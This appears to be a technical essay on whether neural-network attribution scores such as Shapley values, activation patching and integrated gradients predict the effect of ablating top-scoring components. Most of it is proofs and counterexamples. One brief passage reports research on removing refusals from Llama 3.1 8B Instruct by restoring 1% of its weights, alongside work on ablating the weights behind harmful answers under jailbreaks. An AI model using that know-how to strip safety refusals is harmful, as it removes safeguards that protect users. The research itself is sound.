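# When high attribution scores actually identify the components that cause a model behavior

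## Attribution scores, removal and what a guarantee would say

Attribution methods score how much each part of a neural network, or of its input, contributes to a particular behavior. Some methods score inputs, such as the pixels that led an image classifier to its label. Others score components inside the network, such as attention heads, neurons or filters. An engineer who wants a model to stop doing something can score its components, delete or retrain the highest-scoring ones, and expect the behavior to disappear. But a component's score is not the same quantity as the effect of removing it, so this expectation is justified only to the extent that the scores predict the effects of removal.

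### Components, behavior measures and ablation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, and MLP blocks (small networks of neurons) transform each token's vector separately. At the end, the model converts the stream into logits, one number per possible next token, where a higher logit means a more probable token.

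A component is any part of the network that researchers can remove on its own. They choose how finely to divide the network. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted 234 to 1,188 components in their language models when they used attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 when they used single MLP neurons. In image classifiers, the usual component is a convolution filter, a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image.

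A behavior measure is a number that expresses how strongly the model shows the behavior. One much-studied example is a grammatical task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The prompt mentions a trip by Mary and John to a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the right next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured this by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them. Other possible measures include accuracy and the rate of harmful answers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) favors the logit difference because components add to it more or less directly, whereas accuracy changes only when a component pushes the answer across a threshold.

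Ablation means replacing a component's output or weights with a fixed or uninformative value. This value, called the baseline, represents the component's absence and may be zero, an average, or the component's value on another input. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, warn that ablation does not literally remove the component. Its place in the computation remains, and everything downstream receives a value that it may never have received in training.

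Let N be the set of all components. Two functions then describe everything that removal can do to a behavior:

v(S) = the behavior measure when the components in S work normally and the baseline replaces all the others

D(R) = v(N) − v(N∖R)

Here N∖R means N without R, so the removal effect D(R) is the drop in the behavior measure from ablating all of R at once. Top-k removal ablates Tₖ, the k components with the highest scores, and has effect D(Tₖ). A network with n components has 2ⁿ possible sets, far too many to measure. An attribution method condenses the values for all these sets into n numbers, which loses information unless v is very simple.

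### Four families of scores

The leave-one-out score is the most direct. It is the removal effect of one component with all others intact:

LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i}) = D({i})

Activation patching is a leave-one-out score whose baseline comes from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, the values that its components output. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one component's output with the saved value, and records how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the effect concerns the landmark and not, say, the sentence being in English.

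This takes a separate run for every component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching therefore estimates the effect from a gradient. If aᵢ is the component's activation on the original prompt, a′ᵢ its activation on the other one, and F the behavior measure as a function of the activations, then

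AtPᵢ = (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂aᵢ

with the gradient taken at the original prompt. The score measures what the drop would be if F went on in a straight line from where it stands. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield it for all components together.

Integrated gradients average the gradient over a path instead of reading it at one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the method for an input x and a baseline input x′:

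IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The score measures how much feature i contributes to the change in F as all features move together from the baseline to their actual values. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applies this idea to the connections between components in a method called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over five points along the path. Averaging helps when the gradient at the original prompt is zero.

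The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint reward among players. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to the filters of image classifiers. For n components it is

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [v(S∪{i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all sets S that lack i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Equivalently, one rebuilds the network from nothing, component by component, in every possible order, and φᵢ is the average amount that i adds on joining. A leave-one-out score looks only at the last step of such a rebuilding. The Shapley value takes in all the steps, at a cost that grows exponentially with n, so researchers estimate it from a sample of orders.

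All of these agree in a small example. Suppose that three heads A, B and C add 2, 1 and 0.5 to a logit difference, whatever the other heads do, and that the logit difference is 0.5 when all three are ablated. With all three heads present it is v(N) = 4, and without A it is 2, so A's leave-one-out score is 4 − 2 = 2. A contributes 2 in each of the six orders in which the heads can be added, so its Shapley value is also 2. If the logit difference is linear in the activations, the gradient is the same everywhere and both gradient methods return 2 as well. Removing A and B together lowers the logit difference by 3, which is the sum of their scores. Removing any other pair lowers it by less (2.5 for A and C, 1.5 for B and C).

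### Four claims about removal

"High scores identify the responsible components" can mean at least four things. In the table, sᵢ is component i's score under whichever method is used.

| Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|
| (a) The scores of a set add up to the drop from removing it | Σ sᵢ over i in R equals D(R), for every set R |
| (b) The top-k set is the best set of its size to remove | D(Tₖ) ≥ D(R), for every set R of k components |
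| (c) Removing the top-k set is enough to end the behavior | v(N∖Tₖ) ≤ τ, where τ is the level that counts as absence |
| (d) Removing the top-k set leaves other behaviors alone | D(Tₖ) ≈ 0 when the measure of another behavior takes the place of v |

Claim (a) implies claim (b), since the k highest scores have the highest sum. The other claims do not follow as easily. In the example above, (a) and (b) hold perfectly, yet removing A and B leaves a logit difference of 1. The model still prefers the right name, so its accuracy does not change. Claim (d) also remains unsettled, because head A may affect grammar in ways that a logit difference between two names does not measure.

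Real networks are not additive. The heads of one layer add their outputs independently, as Elhage and colleagues stress, but what later layers compute depends on the sum. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that the model still performed well on the name task when they knocked out any single MLP block after the first, but could no longer do the task when they knocked out all of those blocks together. The sum of the eleven small leave-one-out effects is therefore far from the joint effect. Measuring single components more precisely does not solve this problem. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) propose a way to make such estimates more accurate in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, but they also say that accurate single effects do not imply a faithful account of a set.

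Researchers therefore test a weaker form of (a), in which the sums only have to correlate with the true effects. Shah and colleagues ablated random sets of 5% of the 22,720 filters in an image classifier and compared the outputs with the predictions from summed scores. Leave-one-out scores, the best of the existing methods they tried, reached an average correlation of 0.34. Scores they fitted by regression to many random ablations reached 0.65, which is useful for prediction but still well short of equality.

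Evidence for (b) usually comes from a different test. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses two metrics to evaluate scores on input tokens. One correlates summed scores with the effects of random ablations. The other, the top-k drop, measures only the effect of removing the k highest-scoring items. A method can do well on the top-k drop and poorly on the correlation. In a top-k test by Ghorbani and Zou, removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut the accuracy of the image classifier Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty cut it to 8%, whereas removing twenty random filters made no difference. Removing the chosen filters is clearly far more damaging than removing random ones, but another set might do even more damage, since there are more than 10⁶⁶ ways to choose twenty filters out of 17,216.

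Claim (c) can fail even for components whose role is well established. Three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small write the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three reduced the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because other heads compensated.

For (d), an editor can directly use Shah and colleagues' definition of an effective edit, which changes the output by at least δ on the target examples and by at most ε on the rest. One of their edits removed eight filters and cut a classifier's accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20%, with no loss of overall accuracy. This is good evidence for (d) but only partial evidence for (c), because the model still recognizes a fifth of the fences. Removal is not usually this selective. Li and Subramani found that ablating the heads and MLP blocks EAP-IG selected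 for one task hurt performance on that task barely more than ablating those it selected for a different task.

### Necessity and sufficiency

This literature also uses the terms "necessary" and "sufficient", and a set can be one without the other more often than everyday usage suggests. A set is necessary for a behavior if removing it destroys the behavior. For example, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counts a component as necessary if replacing its activation with the average brings the model's preference for the grammatical verb form close to zero. A set S is sufficient if it reproduces the behavior alone, so that v(S) is close to v(N). Claim (c) is that the top-k set is necessary.

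Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish necessity from sufficiency with two toy circuits. In the first, a behavior appears only when components A and B both work, so A is necessary but not sufficient. In the second, either component can produce the behavior alone, so A is sufficient but not necessary. Transformers contain both patterns. A late head that depends on an earlier one is like the first circuit, and a head with a backup is like the second.

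Patching can run in two directions, and each clearly reveals only one of the patterns. Noising tests necessity by putting activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt to find what breaks the behavior. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to find what restores it. When A and B must both work, denoising either one alone changes nothing, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that a greedy denoising search can discard one and keep only the other. Successful denoising also establishes less than v(S) ≈ v(N). An activation copied from late in the clean run already reflects all the upstream computation, so restoring one late neuron may restore a behavior that also needed several earlier components.

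The two kinds of set can differ widely in size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models represent the difference between living and lifeless things. In all four models tested, ablating the 20 connections with the highest EAP-IG scores left less than a tenth of the behavior, by the study's faithfulness measure, but the sets that could sustain the behavior on their own were often large.

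Someone who edits a model for safety needs necessity, together with claim (d). Much research on circuits (the subnetworks responsible for a behavior) tests sufficiency, which doesn't establish necessity. If A and B can each produce the behavior, a circuit consisting of A alone reproduces it perfectly, but the behavior remains after A is deleted. An editor can check (c) and (d) for a particular set of components by ablating it and running evaluations, at least for the prompts and skills that the evaluations cover. Claims (a) and (b) matter earlier, when the editor is choosing the set. If they fail, the scores may point to the wrong components, and a disappointing result leaves it unclear whether the behavior is hard to remove or the set was poorly chosen.

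In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) scored every weight by a gradient estimate of its contribution to harmful answers. They spared the weights that ordinary tasks rely on and set the remaining top-scoring weights, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, to zero. Harmful answers fell sharply, even under jailbreaks (prompts or manipulations that get around a model's refusals), and most general abilities survived. The researchers claim that these weights are necessary for harmful answers but explicitly not that they are sufficient, since a model that keeps only those weights collapses. The result on (d) is good but imperfect, because the edited models also refused more harmless questions about personal finance. When the researchers fine-tuned the edited models on harmful examples, most of the harmful behavior came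 back. D(R) describes a network whose remaining weights stay fixed, so even a large, well-measured drop doesn't establish how much of the behavior further training can restore.

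## What the attribution axioms do and do not guarantee about removal

Researchers often justify an attribution method by the axioms it satisfies, which are properties that its scores have in every network. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a statement such as "integrated gradients satisfy completeness" is a theorem about the method, so it holds for any dataset or architecture. But the axioms mostly constrain how the scores relate to each other and to their total, while someone editing the model needs to know what the behavior measure will be after a particular set of components is removed.

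### The axioms one at a time

Six axioms recur in this literature. In the table, v(∅) is the behavior measure after total removal, when the baseline replaces every component. The last four columns show whether Shapley values (SV), leave-one-out scores (LOO), integrated gradients (IG) and attribution patching (AtP) satisfy each axiom.

| Axiom | Requirement | SV | LOO | IG | AtP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
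| Completeness, or efficiency | The scores sum to v(N) − v(∅) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two behavior measures are the same weighted sum of their scores | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable components get the same score | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Null player, or dummy | A component that never makes a difference gets zero | yes | yes | yes | yes |
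| Sensitivity | If only one component differs from its baseline, and the output changes, its score is not zero | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function of the scored components get the same scores | yes | yes | yes | yes |

For the two gradient methods, "interchangeable" and "never makes a difference" refer to the function F over its whole continuous range, whereas v covers only components that are fully on or fully off. Integrated gradients also satisfies completeness only if F is smooth enough. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) give sufficient conditions in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* and note that the original result was stated too broadly.

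The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies the first four axioms together. Without completeness, the remaining axioms allow a family of scores called semivalues. A semivalue averages a component's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the set the component joins. Leave-one-out scores are semivalues that put all the weight on the largest set. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) explains that the Shapley value gives every set size equal total weight, while the Banzhaf value, another semivalue, gives every set equal weight.

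Each axiom alone implies little about the effects of removing components. Completeness requires only that the scores sum to D(N), the effect of ablating everything, so a method that gave the whole total to one component picked at random would satisfy it. Linearity lets an editor score "harmful answers minus ordinary ability" by subtracting the scores for the two measures, but any errors in those scores carry over. Symmetry gives two copies of a component the same score, but doesn't show whether either copy is enough on its own or both are required.

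The null player axiom guarantees that an irrelevant component scores zero, but not that a component with a zero score is irrelevant, which is what someone editing the model would want to know. Sensitivity comes closer, since it requires a nonzero score for a component that changes the output when it alone differs from its baseline. That condition almost never holds in a working network, where nearly all components differ from their baselines at once, and even when it does hold, attribution patching violates the axiom if the gradient is zero. Implementation invariance ensures that equal functions get equal scores, but predicting removal would require that equal scores imply equal removal effects.

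In the additive case, where each component contributes a fixed amount, linearity, the null player axiom and completeness together imply that each component's score equals its contribution, so claim (a) holds. Every failure of Shapley values below involves components that interact.

### Same scores, different removal effects

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, asked whether Shapley values can show which training examples to keep. Their v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S, but their proofs rely only on v being a set function, so they also apply when S is a set of model components.

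They illustrate the problem with three players, which here are components. In an additive network, each component adds 1/3 to the behavior measure. In a network with duplicates, components 1 and 2 do the same job, and either one alone adds the full 2/3, while component 3 adds 1/3. Component 3 therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3. Component 1 adds 2/3 if it joins before component 2 and nothing if it joins afterwards. Each happens in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is also 1/3, and so is component 2's. All the scores are 1/3 in both networks, but removing only component 1 lowers the measure by 1/3 in the additive network and leaves it unchanged in the network with duplicates.

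| Components removed | Behavior left in the additive network | Behavior left in the network with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

Removing components 1 and 3 leaves one third of the behavior in the additive network and two thirds in the network with duplicates. In the second network, an editor should remove components 1 and 2 instead, but can't tell this from the scores because they are tied.

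This happens because different set functions can have the same Shapley values. With v(∅) set to zero, a set function on three components consists of seven numbers, one for each nonempty set, but the Shapley values are only three weighted sums of these numbers. Subtracting one network's v from the other's gives a function that equals 1/3 when exactly one of components 1 and 2 is present and 0 otherwise. All its Shapley values are zero, because the first of these two components to join adds 1/3 and the second subtracts 1/3, so each one's contributions average to zero over all orders. Adding any nonzero multiple of this function to v therefore changes the removal effects but not the scores.

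The general proof uses the same method. For any set T of at least two components, let u_T(S) be 1 if S contains exactly one member of T and 0 otherwise. The first member of T to join raises the value to 1, and the second returns it to 0. Across all orderings, each member joins first as often as second, so every Shapley value of u_T is zero. Given two sets S₁ and S₂, we choose a T for which u_T(S₁) and u_T(S₂) differ, and add a large positive or negative multiple of u_T to v. Depending on the sign, this can make v larger on either set without changing the scores.

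Wang, Yang and colleagues consider any test, possibly randomized, that uses only the Shapley values to decide whether v(S₁) ≥ v(S₂) or v(S₁) < v(S₂). They score a test by adding its worst-case probability of being correct when v(S₁) ≥ v(S₂) to its worst-case probability of being correct when v(S₁) < v(S₂). A coin flip scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and they prove that no test scores higher. The two sets must differ, and neither may be empty or contain every component. The argument also requires at least three components. The theorem applies directly to removal, because comparing the removal of R₁ and R₂ means comparing v(N∖R₁) and v(N∖R₂).

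The researchers extend the result to other semivalues, including Banzhaf values and leave-one-out scores. The exception is that leave-one-out scores rank single removals correctly, though they don't do the same for pairs. Suppose one network shows a behavior when at least one of its three components works, and another when at least two of its three do. Every leave-one-out score is zero in both networks, but removing two components ends the behavior only in the second.

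The theorem covers the worst case over all set functions, including ones that no trained network would produce, so it doesn't show that Shapley values are usually useless. Ghorbani and Zou did far more damage by removing filters with high Shapley values than by removing random ones. Top-k selection is optimal for some classes of v, such as increasing functions of a sum of component weights. But it isn't enough to assume that v is well behaved in some general sense, since both networks in the table have a measure that stays between 0 and 1 and never rises when a component is removed.

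Computing several kinds of score doesn't solve the problem either. Fried (2026) proves in *What Semivalues Cannot See* that all semivalues together determine only n² − n + 1 of the 2ⁿ − 1 numbers in a set function on n components. For three components they determine all seven, so leave-one-out scores do distinguish the two networks in the table. For four components they determine 13 out of 15, and for ten they determine 91 out of 1,023.

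One of Fried's examples has four components, a, b, c and d. Let v(S) be the square of the number of components in S. A second function adds 1 to v(S) for each of the pairs {a, b} and {c, d} that S contains, and subtracts 1 for each of the pairs {a, c} and {b, d}. Each component belongs to one pair with a bonus and one with a penalty, so every semivalue gives it the same score under both functions. Removing c and d leaves a value of 5 under the second function instead of 4, and removing b and d leaves 3 instead of 4. Both functions fall with every removal, and in both the components reinforce each other.

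The invisible part of a set function contributes zero to every semivalue, so the scores cannot reveal it. How much it matters depends on v. By Fried's measure, semivalues capture at least 90% of several classical ten-player economic games, such as sharing the cost of an airport, but only about 9% of a random ten-player game. Fried expects component attribution to be one of the hard cases but did not measure any networks. Gong and colleagues prove a related result about dormant backups, showing that two units can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects even though only one of them takes over after a removal.

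### From sets to keep to sets to remove

Much of the theory concerns which players to keep. It carries over to removal because the removal effect D is a set function too. Game theorists call it the dual of v, and *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes it as the shortfall in value due to a group of players. D and v have the same Shapley values. To see why, suppose that the components in R are already ablated and component i goes next. The removal effect then grows by

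D(R∪{i}) − D(R) = v(N∖R) − v(N∖(R∪{i}))

This equals what i adds to v when it joins the components outside R∪{i}. Taking the network apart in some order therefore credits each component with the same amount as building it up in the reverse order. The Shapley value averages over all orders, and reversing all of them gives the same collection of orders, so the two averages agree. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (2026) calls this property self-duality. In voting, it means that a voter's power is the same whether measured by winning or by blocking. Leave-one-out scores lack this property, because computing them on D gives v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of a component working alone.

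Shapley values thus describe removal as well as they describe construction, and scoring D instead of v would not improve them. The equality also gives a removal version of a result on selection. *A Unified Framework for Task-Driven Data Quality Management* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) studies how to choose k training examples with the highest joint utility U. It proves that, for any number of examples from four upwards and any k, there is a utility function for which the k examples with the highest Shapley values form the worst set of that size. This holds even if U must be submodular, meaning that an addition helps less when more is already present.

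Their construction for k = 2 works with four items:

| Set | Utility U |
|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 7 |
| 3 alone, or 4 alone | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 8 |
| Any other pair | 9 |
| Any three, or all four | 9 |

Items 1 and 2 have Shapley values of 2.5, and items 3 and 4 have values of 2. The higher values come from what items 1 and 2 achieve alone, which is irrelevant to someone choosing a pair.

Now let U be the removal effect D of four components. Ablating 1 and 2, the top pair, lowers the behavior by 8 out of 9, while ablating any other pair removes it completely. When D is submodular, each further ablation does less damage. The corresponding v is then supermodular, by the general rule for dual games in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008), so the components reinforce each other.

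The same numbers can also be the values of v itself, in which case the components are largely redundant. Removing the top-scoring pair then leaves components 3 and 4, which keep the behavior at its full value of 9. Removing 3 and 4, the lowest-scoring pair, reduces it to 8, while removing any other pair leaves it at 9. Claim (b) therefore fails both when components depend on each other and when they can replace each other.

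The theorem is about rank, and the gap in this example is only one unit in nine, but the loss can be much larger. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trace part of the problem to the symmetry axiom, which gives equivalent items equal scores, so top-k selection tends to pick copies. In a small experiment with 15 training examples, six had one of the two labels, and most of those six were near-copies. They received the highest Shapley values, so selecting the top six or fewer gave examples with only one label, and the classifier learned nothing from them.

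For removal, the analogous problem arises with components that work only together. Suppose that A and B jointly contribute 3, C and E jointly contribute 2, and no component contributes anything without its partner. A and B each have a Shapley value of 1.5, and C and E each have a value of 1. Removing A and B, the two highest-scoring components, only reduces the behavior from 5 to 2, because removing either one already eliminates their joint contribution. Removing A and C reduces it to 0, because it disables both pairs.

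Better scores can't fully repair this, because no ranking of components can be right for every k in every network. Wang, Zeng and colleagues show this with a three-item example. If we treat the items as components and their numbers as removal effects, removing component 1 alone has an effect of 7, and removing component 2 or 3 alone has an effect of 5. Removing component 1 with either of the others has an effect of 9, but removing components 2 and 3 together has an effect of 10. A ranking must put component 1 first to identify the best single removal, but its top two will then include component 1 and miss the best pair.

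### Small changes to continuous inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem for attribution methods that satisfy two of the axioms, completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem applies to inputs with continuous features, such as a loan applicant's income, and concerns how a model's output changes when one feature moves by up to δ in either direction. A user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls, and tries to tell from the scores which is true. For any complete and linear method, the user's worst-case probabilities of being right under the two hypotheses sum to at most 1, as they would with guessing.

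The theorem has two main assumptions. The baseline must include values of the feature more than δ away from its actual value, and the class of possible models must contain functions that follow either hypothesis near the input and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

In the simplest case of the proof, with one feature and a single baseline value x′, completeness forces the score to be f(x) − f(x′). A function that rises through x and one that falls through it can have the same values at x and x′, so they get the same score. For several features, the researchers add up such one-feature functions and use linearity to treat each feature separately. In their experiments on eight standard datasets, integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular Shapley method for input features, performed about as well as guessing in almost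 every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on simple tabular data, but not on images.

This result does not automatically apply to ablation. Ablation moves a component all the way to its baseline, and completeness constrains the effect of that change. The models in the proof are sums of one-feature functions, so each score is exactly the effect of replacing that feature with its baseline, and the scores of a set add up to the joint effect. Claim (a) therefore holds perfectly in the same models where the scores fail for small changes. The theorem also needs features that take many values, whereas ablation treats a component as either on or off. The theorem is more relevant to slightly scaling or shifting activations than to removing them.

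Bilodeau and colleagues advise practitioners to define the question precisely and then query the model, and this advice also applies to removal. One can test whether an output is sensitive to some features by evaluating the model at many random nearby inputs and checking whether the output changes. In their example with ten features, roughly 20,000 evaluations detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never flag an insensitive one. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, whereas testing one candidate set for removal takes only one ablation and one evaluation.

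They also recommend methods that optimize for the task itself. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents one for language models. At each training step, the method draws a random k, keeps roughly the top k components working, patches the others with values from another input, and adjusts the scores so that the behavior survives. The resulting scores are neither complete nor linear, so the theorem does not cover them, but falling outside the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about removal. This training objective favors components that are sufficient for the behavior rather than necessary for it, although the method allows other objectives. When the researchers trained it on refusals, they found that restoring 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before fine-tuning was enough to remove refusals while preserving capabilities. The method still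 produces a single ranking, so it can't be right for every k in every network.

### What survives when removal never raises the behavior

One useful guarantee does hold. Suppose that v is monotone, meaning that ablating a component never raises the behavior measure, whatever else is already gone:

v(S) ≤ v(S∪{i}) for every set S and component i

In a monotone network, adding a component never lowers the output, so every marginal contribution is zero or positive. The Shapley value φᵢ averages component i's marginal contributions and gives each a positive weight, so φᵢ is zero only if all of them are zero. Removing a component with a Shapley value of zero therefore never changes the output, whichever other components are present.

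Let Z be the set of components left after we remove every component with a positive score. If we rebuild Z from the empty set one component at a time, no step changes the behavior measure, so v(Z) = v(∅) and the behavior is at its floor. If that floor is below the threshold τ, claim (c) holds for the removed set. The removed set may be larger than necessary, since ablating one of two components that need each other would have been enough.

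The same proof works for Banzhaf values, which also give every marginal contribution a positive weight. It fails for leave-one-out scores, which are zero for both members of a duplicate pair, and for integrated gradients, which use gradients from only a single path. For example, let F(x₁, x₂) be the larger of x₁ and 2x₂, with both activations equal to 1 and both baselines equal to 0. Along the straight path, 2x₂ is always the larger, so component 1 scores 0 and component 2 scores 2. Removing component 2, the only one with a positive score, leaves F(1, 0) = 1 instead of the floor of 0.

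Even for Shapley values, the guarantee requires scores of exactly zero. Suppose a network has 100 components, and one of them, M, can produce a behavior of size 1 alone. The other 99 can also produce it, but only if all of them work. If we add the components in a random order, M supplies the behavior unless it comes last, so its Shapley value is 0.99. The others share the remaining 0.01 and score about 0.0001 each. Removing M takes away 99% of the total score but leaves the behavior unchanged. Removing any one of the others as well ends it. Researchers who estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders would struggle to distinguish 0.0001 from zero, so they could easily remove only M.

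The guarantee also fails if some components suppress the behavior. Suppose head A alone produces a behavior of 2, head B alone produces 1, and removing both leaves the floor of 0. When both are present, B dampens A and the behavior is 1. B adds 1 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second, so these effects cancel and its Shapley value is 0. A's value is 1, the average of 2 and 0. Removing A, the only component with a positive score, leaves the behavior unchanged at 1 because B alone produces that much.

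Suppression occurs in real models such as GPT-2 small, where Wang, Variengien and colleagues found "negative name mover" heads that lower the logit of the correct name. A negative Shapley value or leave-one-out score proves that v is not monotone, so an editor who finds one can't rely on the guarantee. Having no negative Shapley values doesn't prove that v is monotone, since A and B have values of 1 and 0. In that example, an editor would discover the problem by ablating B alone, which raises the behavior from 1 to 2.

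## When top-k removal is the right choice, and how to choose the set when it is not

Knowing that no ablation raises the behavior is not enough to establish claim (b), that no other set of k components does more damage than the top-k set. That claim needs a stronger assumption about how components combine. Any one of the three assumptions below is sufficient, and they are listed from most to least restrictive.

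### Three sufficient conditions

The most restrictive assumption is that v is additive, so that v(S) = w₀ + Σ wᵢ over the components i in S. Every semivalue of component i then equals wᵢ, so claim (a) holds and claim (b) follows from it.

A weaker assumption is that v is an increasing function of such a sum:

v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ over i in S)

This allows for thresholds and ceilings. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that Shapley values then identify the best set to keep at every size k, and their proof needs only a small change for removal. Ablating R leaves f(w₀ + W − Σ wᵢ over R), where W is the total weight of all components. This is lowest when R contains the k largest weights, so we only have to show that Shapley values rank components by weight. For any two components i and j,

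φᵢ − φⱼ = (1/(n−1)) · Σ [v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j})] / C(n−2, |S|)

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain neither. If wᵢ ≥ wⱼ, every bracket is zero or positive, so φᵢ ≥ φⱼ. Ties are harmless, because φᵢ can equal φⱼ only if every bracket is zero, and then exchanging i for j never changes the behavior. Leave-one-out scores use only the bracket with the largest S, so they may give equal scores to components that differ in other contexts.

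The least restrictive assumption concerns a single group G of k components. Suppose that a member g of G is always worth at least as much as an outsider i:

v(S∪{g}) ≥ v(S∪{i}) for every S that contains neither

Wang, Yang and colleagues give the example of a training set with k clean examples and some mislabeled ones, where replacing a mislabeled example with a clean one never hurts. By the formula above, the members of G have the k highest Shapley values. To see that G is also the best set to remove, take any other set R of k components. R contains some component i outside G and lacks some member g of G. Let Q be what remains when R and g are both ablated. Ablating R leaves Q∪{g}. Ablating g instead of i, along with the rest of R, leaves Q∪{i}, which has no more of the behavior. Repeating such swaps turns R into G without reducing the effect of the removal, so D(G) ≥ D(R). This guarantee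 holds only when k is the size of G, while the two stronger assumptions cover every k.

One bad swap is enough to show that the condition fails. In the earlier network where A works only with B and C works only with E, the top-scoring pair is A and B. But when E is the only other component present, C contributes 2 and A contributes nothing.

Averaging over prompts can also break the conditions. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt if A or B works, and to another prompt if C or E works. On each prompt, the behavior is an increasing function of a weighted sum, and the top two components are the right ones to remove. For the average over both prompts, all four components have a Shapley value of 1/4, so the scores do not distinguish removing A and B, which halves the average, from removing A and C, which leaves it unchanged. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) trace failures in choosing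 training data to the same cause in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*. Validation accuracy averages over examples that need different kinds of training data, whereas correctness on one validation example is much easier to predict from summed Shapley values. An editor who measures behavior as a rate of bad outputs can therefore learn more by scoring different kinds of prompt separately.

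### Best of its size is not the same as enough

Even when claim (b) holds, claim (c) may not. Suppose that A, B and C have weights 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and that the behavior cannot exceed 1:

v(S) = min(1, sum of the weights in S)

This is an increasing function of a weighted sum, so ranking by Shapley value is optimal for every k.

| Components removed | Weight left | Behavior left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1 |
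| A | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 1.2 | 1 |
| C | 1.7 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B and C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

The leave-one-out scores are all 0 because any two components reach the ceiling without the third. The Shapley values are 0.45 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.15 for C. For example, A adds 0.9 when it comes first (in a third of the orders), 0.2 when it follows only B, 0.7 when it follows only C, and nothing when it comes last. Its average over all orders is 0.45.

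Removing A, B or C alone changes nothing, so no single removal does better than removing A. Removing A and B leaves 0.3, less than any other pair leaves, but the behavior ends only when C is removed too. Claim (a) fails because the scores of A and B sum to 0.85, while their joint removal effect is 0.7. An editor who ablated only the top component would wrongly conclude that the scores were unrelated to the behavior, so it helps to measure D(Tₖ) over a range of k before judging a ranking.

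### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real networks will not satisfy these conditions exactly. Suppose instead that the leave-one-out scores of every set of k components sum to within e of that set's removal effect. If T is the top-k set and R is the best set of the same size, then

D(T) ≥ Σ LOOᵢ over T − e ≥ Σ LOOᵢ over R − e ≥ D(R) − 2e

The middle step holds because no set of k components has a higher total score than T. The top-k set therefore falls short of the best by at most 2e. The gap can reach 2e when two sets have equal total scores, but one score overstates its set's effect by e and the other understates its set's effect by e.

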